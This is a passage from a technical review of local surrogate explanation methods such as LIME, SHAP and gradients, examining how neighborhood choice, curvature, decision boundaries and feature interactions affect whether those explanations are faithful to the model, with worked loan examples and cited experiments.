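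Gaudel and colleagues saw the same collapse in a wine dataset with LIME's bins switched off. At σ = 0.1, every weight for a random forest's prediction was zero. At 0.75 and 100, the weights were not zero, but the ranking of the features differed between the two settings. To fix this, they let a mask take any value between 0 and 1, so that a patch can fade slightly instead of vanishing, and use σ to control how far it fades. The weights then approach the gradient of f as σ shrinks.

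For a neural network that classifies the brightness curves of stars, their method had an average R² of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for LIME. Each method ran at its own best width, so the two figures do not come from the same inputs. The best widths for three individual curves were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range that no single default could cover. The remedy does not help with decision trees or random forests, because their outputs are flat almost everywhere and a very local fit correctly returns zeros. It also cannot be used for text, because a word cannot be partly present.

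### Inputs that could not exist

A neighborhood may also contain inputs that nobody would give to the model. Burger tested this on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict income. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 perturbations of five numerical columns: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours. When Gaussian noise changed each column independently, 72.9% of the perturbations broke a physical constraint. The share was 73.2% when the noise preserved the covariances between the columns.

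Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses, which the dataset records as amounts of zero or more. If both are zero for a person, noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no violations. LIME's own sampler broke the constraints in only 0.2% of cases, but on a different set of six columns that left out capital gains and losses. The 73% figure therefore comes from adding normal noise to columns with many zeros and does not apply to LIME in general.

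A bank that scored g on such perturbations would mostly measure agreement about impossible applicants. Only possible applications matter to the refused applicant, although Burger notes that someone testing a model's robustness may want unusual inputs. Burger does not show that surrogates fit worse on the impossible applicants.

Even with a realistic evaluation distribution, surrogates with similar scores may give different explanations. In another experiment, Burger trained a random forest on six Adult columns and fitted surrogates to 1,500 records resampled from each person's nearest neighbors. Burger then shuffled some or all of the columns separately, which breaks the relationships between features, and fitted new surrogates. On 50 similar records held out for scoring, the mean squared disagreement stayed between 0.00641 and 0.00658, but the feature with the largest weight changed for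 16% to 20% of the people. Chance accounts for part of this, since a fresh unshuffled sample changed the top feature for 8%.

The error at x0 fell from 0.043 before the shuffling to 0.034 after it, a change that the score on the neighbors did not show. Surrogates from LIME's own sampler did worse on both measures, with a disagreement of 0.017 and an error at x0 of 0.089, and they had a different top feature for 90% of the people. That sampler differs from the others in several ways, so Burger does not attribute the gap to any one difference.

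### Eight methods as one fit

Han and colleagues show that the choice of region also explains much of the disagreement between explanation methods. They define local function approximation as the search for

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)], over g in G

where ξ is random noise that turns x0 into a perturbation. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on that perturbation, either in their outputs or in their slopes. The table gives the noise and the loss for each of the eight methods that fit this definition. Its last column applies each method to the parabola at x0 = 3, with 0 as the value of a removed feature.

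| Method | Neighborhood | What g has to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x0 plus normal noise | Outputs | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | x0 plus normal noise | Slopes | 6 |
| Gradient | x0 plus vanishing noise | Slopes | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | x0 times a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 9 |
| Gradient × input | x0 times a number close to 1 | Slopes | 18 |
| LIME | Random masks, exponential kernel | Outputs | 9 |
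| Kernel SHAP | Random masks, SHAP's kernel | Outputs | 9 |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Changes in output | 9 |

All of these numbers are correct. The slope of f at 3 is 6, and f falls by 9 when x goes from 3 to 0. It would fall by 18 if the slope stayed at 6 over that whole interval.

The region used for scoring can determine which method scores best. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network for life expectancy. For each explanation, they altered the features it ranked lowest and measured how much the network's output changed, because unimportant features should have little effect. When they set the features to zero, LIME, kernel SHAP, occlusion and the two methods that multiply by x0 did best. When they added normal noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. A benchmark using only one of these tests would have favored the methods whose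 neighborhoods resembled that test.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be faithful in every neighborhood unless f is as simple as the surrogate. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in the family G can achieve over all possible inputs. If g* explains x0 and has a loss of at most ε throughout some neighborhood, there is always another neighborhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

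To prove this, we can choose the new neighborhood to be the straight line from x0 to the input at which g* has its largest loss over the whole domain. The largest loss on the line is then the largest loss of g* anywhere. Since g* belongs to G, this loss is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss in the family.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighborhood starts at x0 but can extend to the far end of the domain, which most people would not call local. The bound also applies to the largest loss, so the average loss over the same line might be small. If f is linear and G contains all linear models, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem gives no useful bound.

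For the parabola on inputs from −10 to 10, with absolute error as the loss, the best line over the whole range is the constant 50. It is never off by more than 50, so d(f, G) = 50. By the theorem, the line fitted at x0 = 1 with σ = 0.1 must be off by at least 50 somewhere. Its error is 121 at x = −10 but never exceeds 0.03 within 0.2 of x0. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighborhood, and their experiment with the two kinds of perturbation supports this more directly than the theorem does. Neither result shows how far the bank can move from the applicant before g fails. That distance depends on how quickly f bends.

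## Curvature and nearby decision boundaries

Suppose that f is smooth and has one feature, and that its slope changes by at most L for each unit that the input moves. The tangent at x0 keeps the slope that f has there. At a distance t from x0, that slope is wrong by at most L·t, and adding up these errors on the way out to a distance r gives the most the tangent can be off:

∫₀ʳ L·t dt = (L/2)·r²

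The bound also holds with many features if L limits how fast the whole gradient changes, because the same argument applies along the straight line from x0 to any other input. For the parabola x², L is 2 and the tangent's error is exactly r², so no tighter bound holds for every f. Solving the bound for r shows that the bank can move a distance of at least √(2ε/L) from the applicant before the tangent's error exceeds ε.

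L measures curvature, not steepness. A straight line with a slope of 1,000 has an L of 0, and a linear surrogate fits it perfectly. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) make the same point about other measures of how much a function varies, arguing that only the variation that no line can capture makes a model hard to explain.

### A gentle and a steep logistic curve

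In a classifier, steepness and curvature usually come together, because the output has to stay between 0 and 1. Take the logistic curve

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

where x is an applicant's debt on some standard scale and k sets how sharply the risk rises. Its curvature is never more than k² / (6√3), so L is about 0.096·k². Put the applicant where f is 0.80, and compare a gentle curve (k = 1) with a steep one (k = 10).

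| Distance from x0 | Bound, gentle | Largest error, gentle | Bound, steep | Largest error, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 4.8 | 1.4 |

Making the curve ten times as steep multiplies L by 100, so the tangent is accurate to within 0.05 only up to 0.102 on either side of x0, instead of 1.02. Beyond that, the steep curve's tangent soon gives probabilities above 1.

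LIME and similar methods fit a least-squares line, whose slope is the average slope of f over the neighborhood if the perturbations come from a normal distribution (Stein's lemma). With σ = 1, the gentle curve's average slope is 0.155, close to its slope of 0.16 at x0, and the line has an R² of 0.92. The steep curve has a slope of 1.6 at x0 but an average slope of only 0.39, because f is almost flat over most of the neighborhood. The R² is still 0.73, so someone who saw only that score might not suspect that the line's slope is about a quarter of the curve's slope at x0.

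The least-squares line fits that neighborhood much better than the tangent, with an RMSE of 0.24 against 1.26. It also reaches 0.5 at the right place, after debt falls by 0.14, while the tangent reaches it only after a fall of 0.19. But an applicant who can change debt by only 0.01 needs the tangent, because the least-squares line understates the effect of that change fourfold. Plumb and colleagues prefer the fitted line because one can choose the size of its neighborhood. In their example of a wavy function, two inputs 0.1 apart have very different tangents, while a line fitted across the whole interval follows the general trend.

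The Taylor bound also limits the error of the least-squares line. The tangent is one of the lines that least squares could have chosen, so the best line's RMSE is at most the tangent's. For d features and normal perturbations, that gives

RMSE ≤ (L/2)·σ²·√(d(d + 2))

The limit is 0.87·L·σ² with one feature and 20.5·L·σ² with the bank's forty features, because perturbations that change forty features at once land much further from x0. The limit is pessimistic if f curves in only a few directions.

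### Networks made of linear pieces

Many neural networks are not smooth. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, everything left in the network is addition and multiplication by fixed weights, so the network is exactly linear for all inputs that switch the same units on. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that these inputs form a convex region with flat sides, and that the distance from x0 to the nearest side is

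min over units j of |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖

where zⱼ is the input to unit j and ∇zⱼ is its gradient. Calculating this takes access to the inside of the network. The result also applies to the scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities, and that last step adds curvature of its own.

Inside the region, the tangent to those scores is exact, but the region may be tiny. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network to recognize handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The 10,000 test images lay in 10,000 different regions, and the median distance from an image to the nearest side of its region was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing one pixel by a single shade of gray moves the image by about 0.004. A very small change to a typical image can therefore change the network's slopes.

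A line may still fit over a neighborhood larger than one region. A thousand short segments can trace the parabola so closely that the best line is almost the same for both, even though every segment is a separate region. The fit depends on how much the slope changes from one region to the next, which cannot be inferred from the size of a region.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely the kinks are packed near the data. They add a little random noise to the thresholds at which units switch on, calculate the expected amount of kink per unit volume around an input, and average over the data. They show that this density puts an upper limit on how much the network's output varies across the data. They also reproduce the earlier finding that the number of regions near the training data falls sharply late in training,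 so a line may fit the same network better or worse depending on when in training it is examined. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) tracks an upper limit on the number of regions around each data point during training, and finds relatively few regions when the radius is small.

### Trees and their steps

A decision tree is flat inside each of its boxes and jumps at the thresholds between them. The same is true of forests and boosted ensembles, which add up many trees. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no information about any feature, and L does not exist because the slope is infinite at a jump.

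A wide enough neighborhood does pick up the steps, but the weight it produces depends heavily on the width. If f jumps by J at a distance d from x0, the best line under normal perturbations has the slope

J·φ(d/σ) / σ

where φ is the standard normal density. Say the predicted risk rises by 0.40 when debt increases by 1. At σ = 0.2 the slope is 0.000003, and 5,000 perturbations would almost certainly all miss the step. The slope is 0.097 at σ = 1 and falls back to 0.031 at σ = 5. It is greatest when the width equals the distance to the step. None of these numbers is the slope of f, which has no slope to find, and no line fitted to a single step in this way can have an R² above 0.64.

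Ensembles are easier to approximate with a line than single trees. If hundreds of trees split on debt at slightly different values, their sum is a step function with many small steps, and a line can fit it fairly well over a range that covers many of them.

### A boundary that bends

A linear surrogate of a classifier has a straight decision boundary. If the classifier's own boundary curves gently, the two models give different labels to few nearby inputs. Suppose that x0 lies on a circular boundary of radius R, and that the surrogate's boundary is the tangent to the circle at x0. At a distance t along the tangent, the gap between the tangent and the circle is about t²/(2R) wide, and the models give different labels only to inputs in that gap. If the perturbed inputs are normally distributed around x0 with standard deviation σ, the fraction that falls in the gap is about 0.2·σ/R, or 2% when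 σ is a tenth of R.

Local explanations are less reliable near a boundary that winds back and forth. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary patients who have similar cholesterol, similar sodium intake and the same diagnosis. The boundary near them is jagged, so the gradient makes cholesterol the top feature for one and sodium for the other. With a smoother boundary, both get the same top feature. Each explanation could be right about the slope of f at one point, but a doctor who saw both would not learn much about how the model treats such patients.

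### A boundary on either side

Let f be 1 when x is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that recognizes healthy patients might treat body temperature this way, since both fever and hypothermia are bad signs. Set x0 to 0 and draw perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

Raising x and lowering x have the same effect on f, so the best-fitting line is flat. Its height is 0.68, the share of perturbations inside the band, and its R² is 0. It assigns every input to class 1, which agrees with f's label 68% of the time. Because the feature's weight is zero, a reader would conclude that the feature does not matter, although it is the only feature f uses and a change of 1 in either direction flips the class.

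More perturbations would only bring the weight closer to zero. A narrower neighborhood doesn't help either. At σ = 0.3, the flat line agrees with f on 99.9% of perturbations, so the accuracy score improves but the explanation is no more informative. Moving x0 to 0.5 gives a weight of −0.22 and an R² of 0.21. The weight correctly indicates that raising x lowers the output. It also implies that lowering x won't change the class, but a decrease of 1.5 flips it too.

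The failure here comes from fitting one line to both directions. Separate lines for increases and decreases from 0 have slopes of −0.64 and +0.64, each with an R² of 0.68. Tabular LIME's bins also help, because its mask records whether x stays in the same bin, not whether it goes up or down. Suppose the data follow the same normal distribution and x0 is just above 0, in the bin from 0 to 0.67. All of that bin lies inside the band, as do 58% of the perturbations from the other three bins, so the weight on staying in the bin is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. The user learns that the feature matters, but not in which direction or how far it would have to move to change the prediction.

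### A boundary out of reach

If the whole neighborhood lies on one side of the boundary, f's output may hardly vary there. Suppose f is 1 when x exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, with x0 still at 0 and σ at 1. Only about three perturbations in ten million cross the boundary, so a sample of 5,000 nearly always contains only zeros, and every surrogate weight is then zero. This describes the neighborhood correctly but is useless to a refused applicant who asks what would have led to approval.

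The usual solution is to make sure that the sample contains both classes. Laugel and colleagues do this by sampling around the nearest point of the boundary. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019), in *FAT Forensics*, a software package for examining models, suggest MixUp, which creates new inputs by blending existing ones. They write that it guarantees a local sample with both classes. Shrestha and colleagues describe US-LIME, which filters the sample in two steps to favor inputs near both the boundary and x0.

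The weights from these methods describe the decision boundary instead of the model's behavior around the applicant. The boundary may be far from the applicant, and two applicants on opposite sides of it could receive much the same explanation. The methods also require a boundary, which a model that predicts a number, such as a house price or a temperature, does not have.

### Measurements on real models

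Bouyahia and Kalogeratos trained a network with four hidden layers on each of eight datasets and used R² to measure how well LIME's linear surrogates fit it. The R² averaged 0.89 for a diabetes dataset and 0.87 for house prices in Ames, Iowa, but between 0.24 and 0.55 for the other six. When they varied the network's depth, the R² often fell below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. This is lower than any value in their main results, even though those networks also had more than three hidden layers.

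A low R² can also mean that f is flat or noisy near x0, but this seems unlikely for the California house prices. The linear surrogate's R² was 0.30, while a tree with softened splits reached 0.96, so f varied near x0 in a pattern that a more flexible surrogate could follow. On the Ames data, however, the linear surrogate beat both kinds of tree tested.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the left-hand side of the Taylor bound directly. Their local linearity measure is the largest gap between a function and its tangent anywhere in a small region:

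γ(ε, x0) = max |ℓ(x0 + δ) − ℓ(x0) − δ·∇ℓ(x0)| over all δ of size at most ε

The function ℓ is the network's loss, here minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The networks studied were image classifiers undergoing adversarial training, in which a search procedure keeps altering the training images to fool the network. The search could change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

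γ was around 10 when the search took only one or two steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. An error of 10 in the loss corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the probability, and an error of 0.1 to a factor of about 1.1. The networks had the same design and training images, so neither the design nor the images determine how well a tangent fits. A surrogate of the probability itself might do better than the larger error implies, because the logarithm magnifies differences between probabilities close to zero.

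Hill and colleagues use the shape of the decision boundary to estimate the uncertainty of individual explanations. Their method, GPEC, first collects points on the boundary and compares the distance between them along the boundary with the straight-line distance. These distances are equal if the boundary is straight, but the distance along the boundary is longer if it winds. GPEC then treats existing explanations as evidence about a new one, and gives an existing explanation less weight if the boundary between its input and the new one is long and winding. The less evidence remains, the higher the uncertainty GPEC assigns to the new explanation.

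Hill and colleagues tested GPEC by simplifying models step by step and checking whether its uncertainty fell. It fell from 2.67 to 0.25 for a boosted-tree model of credit risk and from 0.38 to 0.06 for a network that classifies pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it barely changed (0.029 to 0.028). The uncertainty from BayesLIME, a version of LIME that estimates its own sampling error, stayed nearly level on the census data but fell from 2.45 to 0.74 on handwritten digits, so GPEC was not the only method to respond to simpler models. Hill and colleagues did not check whether surrogates fit worse where GPEC's uncertainty is high, which would be the most useful thing to know here.

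In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) try to find the regions where a model is roughly linear and fit the surrogate only there. For each feature, they plot the model's predictions against the feature's values and fit a small regression around every data point. They then group points with similar trends, which divides the feature's range into intervals. The surrogate for x0 uses the real data points that share x0's interval in every feature. Users don't have to choose a kernel width, and repeated runs give identical explanations.

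They compared their method with LIME on 20 predictions from each of two models:

| | Engine life (boosted trees) | Air temperature (neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| MASALA | 35.9 | 0.50 |
| LIME, width 0.1 | 70.8 | 0.00 |
| LIME, width 0.5 | 70.8 | 1.16 |
| LIME, width 1 | 67.0 | 4.66 |

The figures are average errors at x0 itself, a measure that Anwar and colleagues call fidelity and chose because they distrust scores on perturbations. It does not test the surrogate's slopes. On the temperature data, the narrowest LIME had no measurable error even though its weights varied a lot from run to run. MASALA's lead on the engine data is more informative, since LIME could not match the model even at x0. However, MASALA's intervals come from one feature at a time, so the model might still combine features differently for data points that share all of x0's intervals.

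### Training the model to suit the surrogate

If f bends too much for a linear surrogate, one can change f instead. Plumb and colleagues do this during training with a penalty called ExpO. For each training example, ExpO samples perturbations around it, fits a line to the model's outputs by least squares and adds the line's mean squared error to the training loss. This penalizes only the part of the outputs that a line cannot reproduce, whatever the line's slope.

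They tested ExpO on seven regression problems, six of which are in the table. All outcomes are scaled to a variance of 1. Disagreement is the mean squared difference between the predictions of LIME's surrogate and those of the model on perturbations around unseen examples.

| Dataset | Disagreement, normal | Disagreement, ExpO | Prediction error, normal | Prediction error, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
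| Car fuel economy | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Music | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Red wine quality | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Song release year | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.583 | 0.557 |

On a seventh dataset, where the relationship was almost linear, both errors were already tiny and ExpO reduced them further. For a model that predicts deaths in hospital, ExpO reduced the disagreement from 0.182 to 0.051. Accuracy was 83.4% with ExpO and 83.0% without it, a difference within the margin of error. A model could also lower its disagreement by becoming flatter everywhere, but that would presumably make its predictions worse, and these models' predictions did not get worse. Two standard penalties on the size of a network's weights had no significant effect on the disagreement.

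Plumb and colleagues also checked whether people could use the better explanations. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, and saw a new explanation after every change. The 54 people in the final analysis needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal one. Of these, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 chose the normal model's, and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the normal model said it got them to the target more easily. Plumb and colleagues suspect that the model's unpredictable jumps sometimes landed these participants on the target by luck.

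Lee and colleagues also trained networks to be locally linear, but their aim was to make gradients stable. They added a penalty that pushes the boundaries of the linear regions away from the training data. On the handwritten digits, the median distance to the nearest region boundary grew from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98%, and to 0.0297 when they accepted 97% accuracy. The benefit was much smaller for a larger network that sorts photographs into 256 categories. The typical change in the gradient between a photograph and random inputs close to it fell by only about 6%, from 777 to 732, while accuracy went from 80.7% to 80.8%.

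Qin and colleagues penalized γ to make networks more robust to adversarial examples, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the same kind of gap to prevent failures in a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training. These penalties aren't designed for explanations. They act on the loss at very small distances, so a surrogate fitted over a wider neighborhood could still be a poor match.

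Only someone who controls the model can retrain it, so the bank could do this but an auditor who can only query f could not. Retraining also replaces the model that people wanted to understand. Plumb and colleagues' retrained housing model relied more than the normally trained one on the social status of a neighborhood's residents, and less on the distance to jobs, access to highways and property tax. If the old model refused an applicant, an explanation of the new model would be more faithful to the model it describes, but it would not explain the refusal.

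## Feature interactions

Two or more features interact when their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. For example, a hospital may have a mains supply and a backup generator. While the mains works, the generator makes no difference to whether the lights stay on, but if the mains fails, the lights stay on only if the generator works. No single number describes the generator's effect, because that effect depends on whether the mains is working.

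For two features that a mask keeps (1) or removes (0), the size of the interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

If f is 1 when the lights are on and 0 when they are off, the interaction for the hospital is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the refused applicant, the interaction is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.18. This is the difference between the effect of missed payments when debt is high (0.40) and their effect when debt is typical (0.22).

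On masks, a linear surrogate that includes every feature can miss only interactions. Each masked feature has just two values, and a straight line goes through any two points, so the shape of f between them doesn't matter. Raw feature values allow smaller changes than masks do, and on them a smooth interaction is a kind of curvature that usually fades as the neighborhood shrinks. For example, if f = x₁·x₂ and the perturbations are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.1, the best linear fit around (1, 1) has an R² of 0.995. Around (0, 0), however, the R² is 0 at any perturbation width.

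### Splitting a function into parts

Statisticians separate interactions from single-feature effects with the functional ANOVA, which writes f as a constant plus one part for each feature, one for each pair, one for each triple and so on. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines each part as the average of f with that part's features held fixed, minus the parts for all smaller subsets of those features. The averages depend on how the other features vary, so the same f can have different decompositions under different distributions.

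For masks, the decomposition has a simple form, also known as the Fourier expansion. Let uᵢ be +1 if the mask keeps feature i and −1 if it removes it. Then

f = c₀ + Σ cᵢuᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + …

With all four masks equally likely, the loan example becomes

f = 0.495 + 0.105·u₁ + 0.155·u₂ + 0.045·u₁u₂

where u₁ stands for debt and u₂ for missed payments. Setting both to +1 gives the applicant's 0.80. The last coefficient is a quarter of the interaction of 0.18.

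### The highest possible R²

Suppose that a fair coin decides separately for each feature whether a perturbation keeps it. Every term after the constant then has an average of zero, and no two terms are correlated. A linear surrogate can match the constant and the single-feature terms exactly. It can do nothing about the others, just as no line could match the Z² term of the parabola. Its R² is therefore at most the single-feature share of the variance:

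highest R² = Σcᵢ² / (Σcᵢ² + Σcᵢⱼ² + …)

For the loan this is 0.945.

The surrogate's weight on feature i is 2cᵢ, the average change in f from adding the feature, taken over all combinations of the other features. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf index and use it to measure voting power. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derive the weights and the R² when a mask keeps each feature independently, whatever the probabilities.

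The table applies these formulas to some simple functions. AND is 1 only if the mask keeps every feature. XOR is 1 if the mask keeps exactly one of two features.

| Function | f at x0 | Each weight | g at x0 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains or generator | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| AND of two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| AND of three | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AND of five | 1 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
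| XOR of two | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

For an AND of k features, each weight is 1/2^(k−1) and R² is k/(2^k − 1). With five features, removing any one takes f from 1 to 0, but each weight is only 0.06 because in most perturbations another of the five is already missing, and removing one more changes nothing. The hospital example has the same weights and R² as an AND of two features, but removing either power source alone has no effect.

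XOR is worse because the weights don't even identify the right features. Adding a feature raises f by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present, so the two effects cancel. This can also happen in trained models. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) fits several kinds of model to data generated with the formula x₁²·x₂·(1 + x₃), where 1 + x₃ averages zero. The average effect of x₁ was close to zero in every fitted model, although x₁ strongly affects individual predictions.

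LIME's image sampler flips a fair coin for each patch. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) tested LIME on a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of a chosen shape is bright. When the shape covered p patches of a handwritten digit, each patch received a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), as the formula predicts. They conclude that LIME explains such detectors meaningfully, which is fair if the user wants to know which patches matter. But the user can learn little from the size of the weights about what happens when one patch disappears.

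### How sampling moves interactions into the weights

If perturbations keep features more often than they remove them, a linear fit absorbs part of each interaction. For two features, let p₂ be the probability that a mask keeps feature 2. The weight on feature 1 is then

w₁ = f(1,0) − f(0,0) + p₂ × interaction

With more features, Marichal and Mathonet's formula adds larger interactions in the same way, multiplying each by the probability that all its other members are present.

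The kernel in the loan example halves the weight of a perturbation for each replaced feature, which has the same effect as keeping each feature with probability 2/3. The formula gives missed payments a weight of 0.22 + (2/3) × 0.18 = 0.34, the weight the applicant received. So 0.12 of the 0.34 comes from the interaction with debt, and the weight on debt includes the same 0.12.

For XOR, the explanation depends heavily on how often the masks keep each feature. Raising the keep-probability from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both weights from 0 to −0.8 and increases R² from 0 to 0.78. The new weights are roughly right for small changes, since removing either feature alone takes f from 0 to 1. But the surrogate predicts 1.62 when both are removed, although f is 0 there. Only 1% of the perturbations remove both, so this error hardly affects R². With a keep-probability of 0.1, both weights would be +0.8.

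Interactions between words may also explain a puzzling result for text. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), the word "came" had a negative weight at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25. If f had no interactions between words, the weight would be the same at every width, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the small ridge penalty.

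LIME's text sampler also makes the masks correlated, because it first draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely. If one word survives, the others are more likely to have survived too, so each word's presence partly predicts the others'. In a long text with equally weighted perturbations, the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau give each word in an AND of k words a weight of about 6/((k + 1)(k + 2)), and the R² is 3/(k + 2). For five words, the weight is 0.14 and the R² is 0.43, compared with 0.06 and 0.16 for independent masks, even though the model and its interaction are the same. XOR still gets zero weights, because its positive and negative effects remain balanced.

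Correlated features can also hide an interaction. When x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, x₁·x₂ is almost x₁², which a curve in x₁ alone can reproduce. In *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026), two features mattered only through their product. A purely additive method detected them well when they were strongly correlated, but less well when the correlation was weaker.

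### How SHAP divides interactions

SHAP gives each feature its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. With three features, according to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), the value for feature 1 is

φ₁ = f₁ + ½(f₁₂ + f₁₃) + ⅓f₁₂₃

In this example, SHAP starts from the typical borrower's 0.28. High debt alone adds 0.12, missed payments alone add 0.22, and the interaction between them adds 0.18. SHAP assigns half of the interaction to each feature, giving values of 0.21 for high debt and 0.31 for missed payments. Their total is exactly right, but the applicant cannot tell from these values that 0.18 of it depends on having both problems.

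Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, illustrate the loss with two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, whose features are independent and average zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), both models return 3 and SHAP gives every feature a value of 1. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 2.

In another of their examples, a university scores applicants by g + d − 2gd and admits those with a score above 0. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for women, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the university rejects her. Her gender alone contributes +1 and its half of the interaction contributes −1, so the SHAP value for gender is 0. The SHAP value for department is 0 for the same reason. A man applying to that department would score 2 and be admitted, yet someone using SHAP to check for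 discrimination would find none in her case.

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove more generally that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a model only if the model belongs to a family without interactions. Their proof covers the version of SHAP that also accounts for correlations in the data. SHAP values may still be useful for other models, since a small interaction may do little harm.

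### Measuring what SHAP leaves out

Shapley residuals measure this loss for each feature. Kumar and colleagues list how much the output changes when the feature is added to each possible combination of the others. They then look for a function that changes by those amounts when the feature is added and stays constant when any other feature is added. Such a function exists only if the feature doesn't interact with any other. Otherwise they find the best fit by least squares, and the remaining mismatches are the residual. The feature's SHAP value is the best-fitting function's value with all features present minus its value with none.

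For the applicant's debt, the function would have to rise by 0.12 when debt is added first and by 0.30 when it is added after missed payments, but stay the same whenever missed payments are added. No function meets all these conditions. The closest one is off by 0.045 at each of the four steps, and its total rise of 0.21 is debt's SHAP value.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. The tree gave a probability of 0.01 for a light level of 320 at 10 o'clock. Learning the light level raises the expected probability from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is already known. The SHAP value for light is the average of these changes, +0.16 and −0.24, or −0.04, which makes light look unimportant even though the large residual shows that it matters.

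An exact residual requires the output for every combination of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. The bank's forty features have about a trillion combinations. A residual may also reflect the data instead of the model. If SHAP uses averages that account for correlations, even the linear model x₁ + 3x₂ has non-zero residuals when its features are correlated. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the residuals help people make better decisions.

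### How often interactions appear in explanations

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020), a random forest gives a two-year-old boy in second class on the *Titanic* a 96% chance of survival. LIME and SHAP disagree about the sign of all three features:

| | Age | Sex | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

Gosiewska and Biecek trace the problem to an interaction by adding the features one at a time. Traveling in second class lowers the boy's chances by 7 percentage points if his age is still unknown, because most second-class passengers were adults, but raises his chances by 48 points if his age is already known.

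The iBreakDown method searches for pairs of features that interact. It calculates the effect of each feature alone and the interaction of each pair, ranks them all by size, and works down the list. A pair enters the explanation only if neither of its features is already in it, so its interaction must be larger than either feature's own effect.

They applied this to 50 predictions from each of four models on 28 classification datasets, 5,600 explanations in total. They report that about 71% contained interactions and conclude that additive explanations are not reliable enough. But the counts in their own tables add up to only 2,036 explanations, or 36%:

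| Model | Explanations with an interaction |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 51% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 46% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 15% |

The last row is a problem for the method because iBreakDown reported interactions in 205 of 1,400 explanations of models that sum trees of depth 1. Each of these trees splits on a single feature, so their sum has no interactions. Almost all of the 205 explanations came from four datasets, and in three of those every explanation had at least one interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. Converting the sum into a probability may also contribute, because the S-shaped conversion makes an additive score non-additive.

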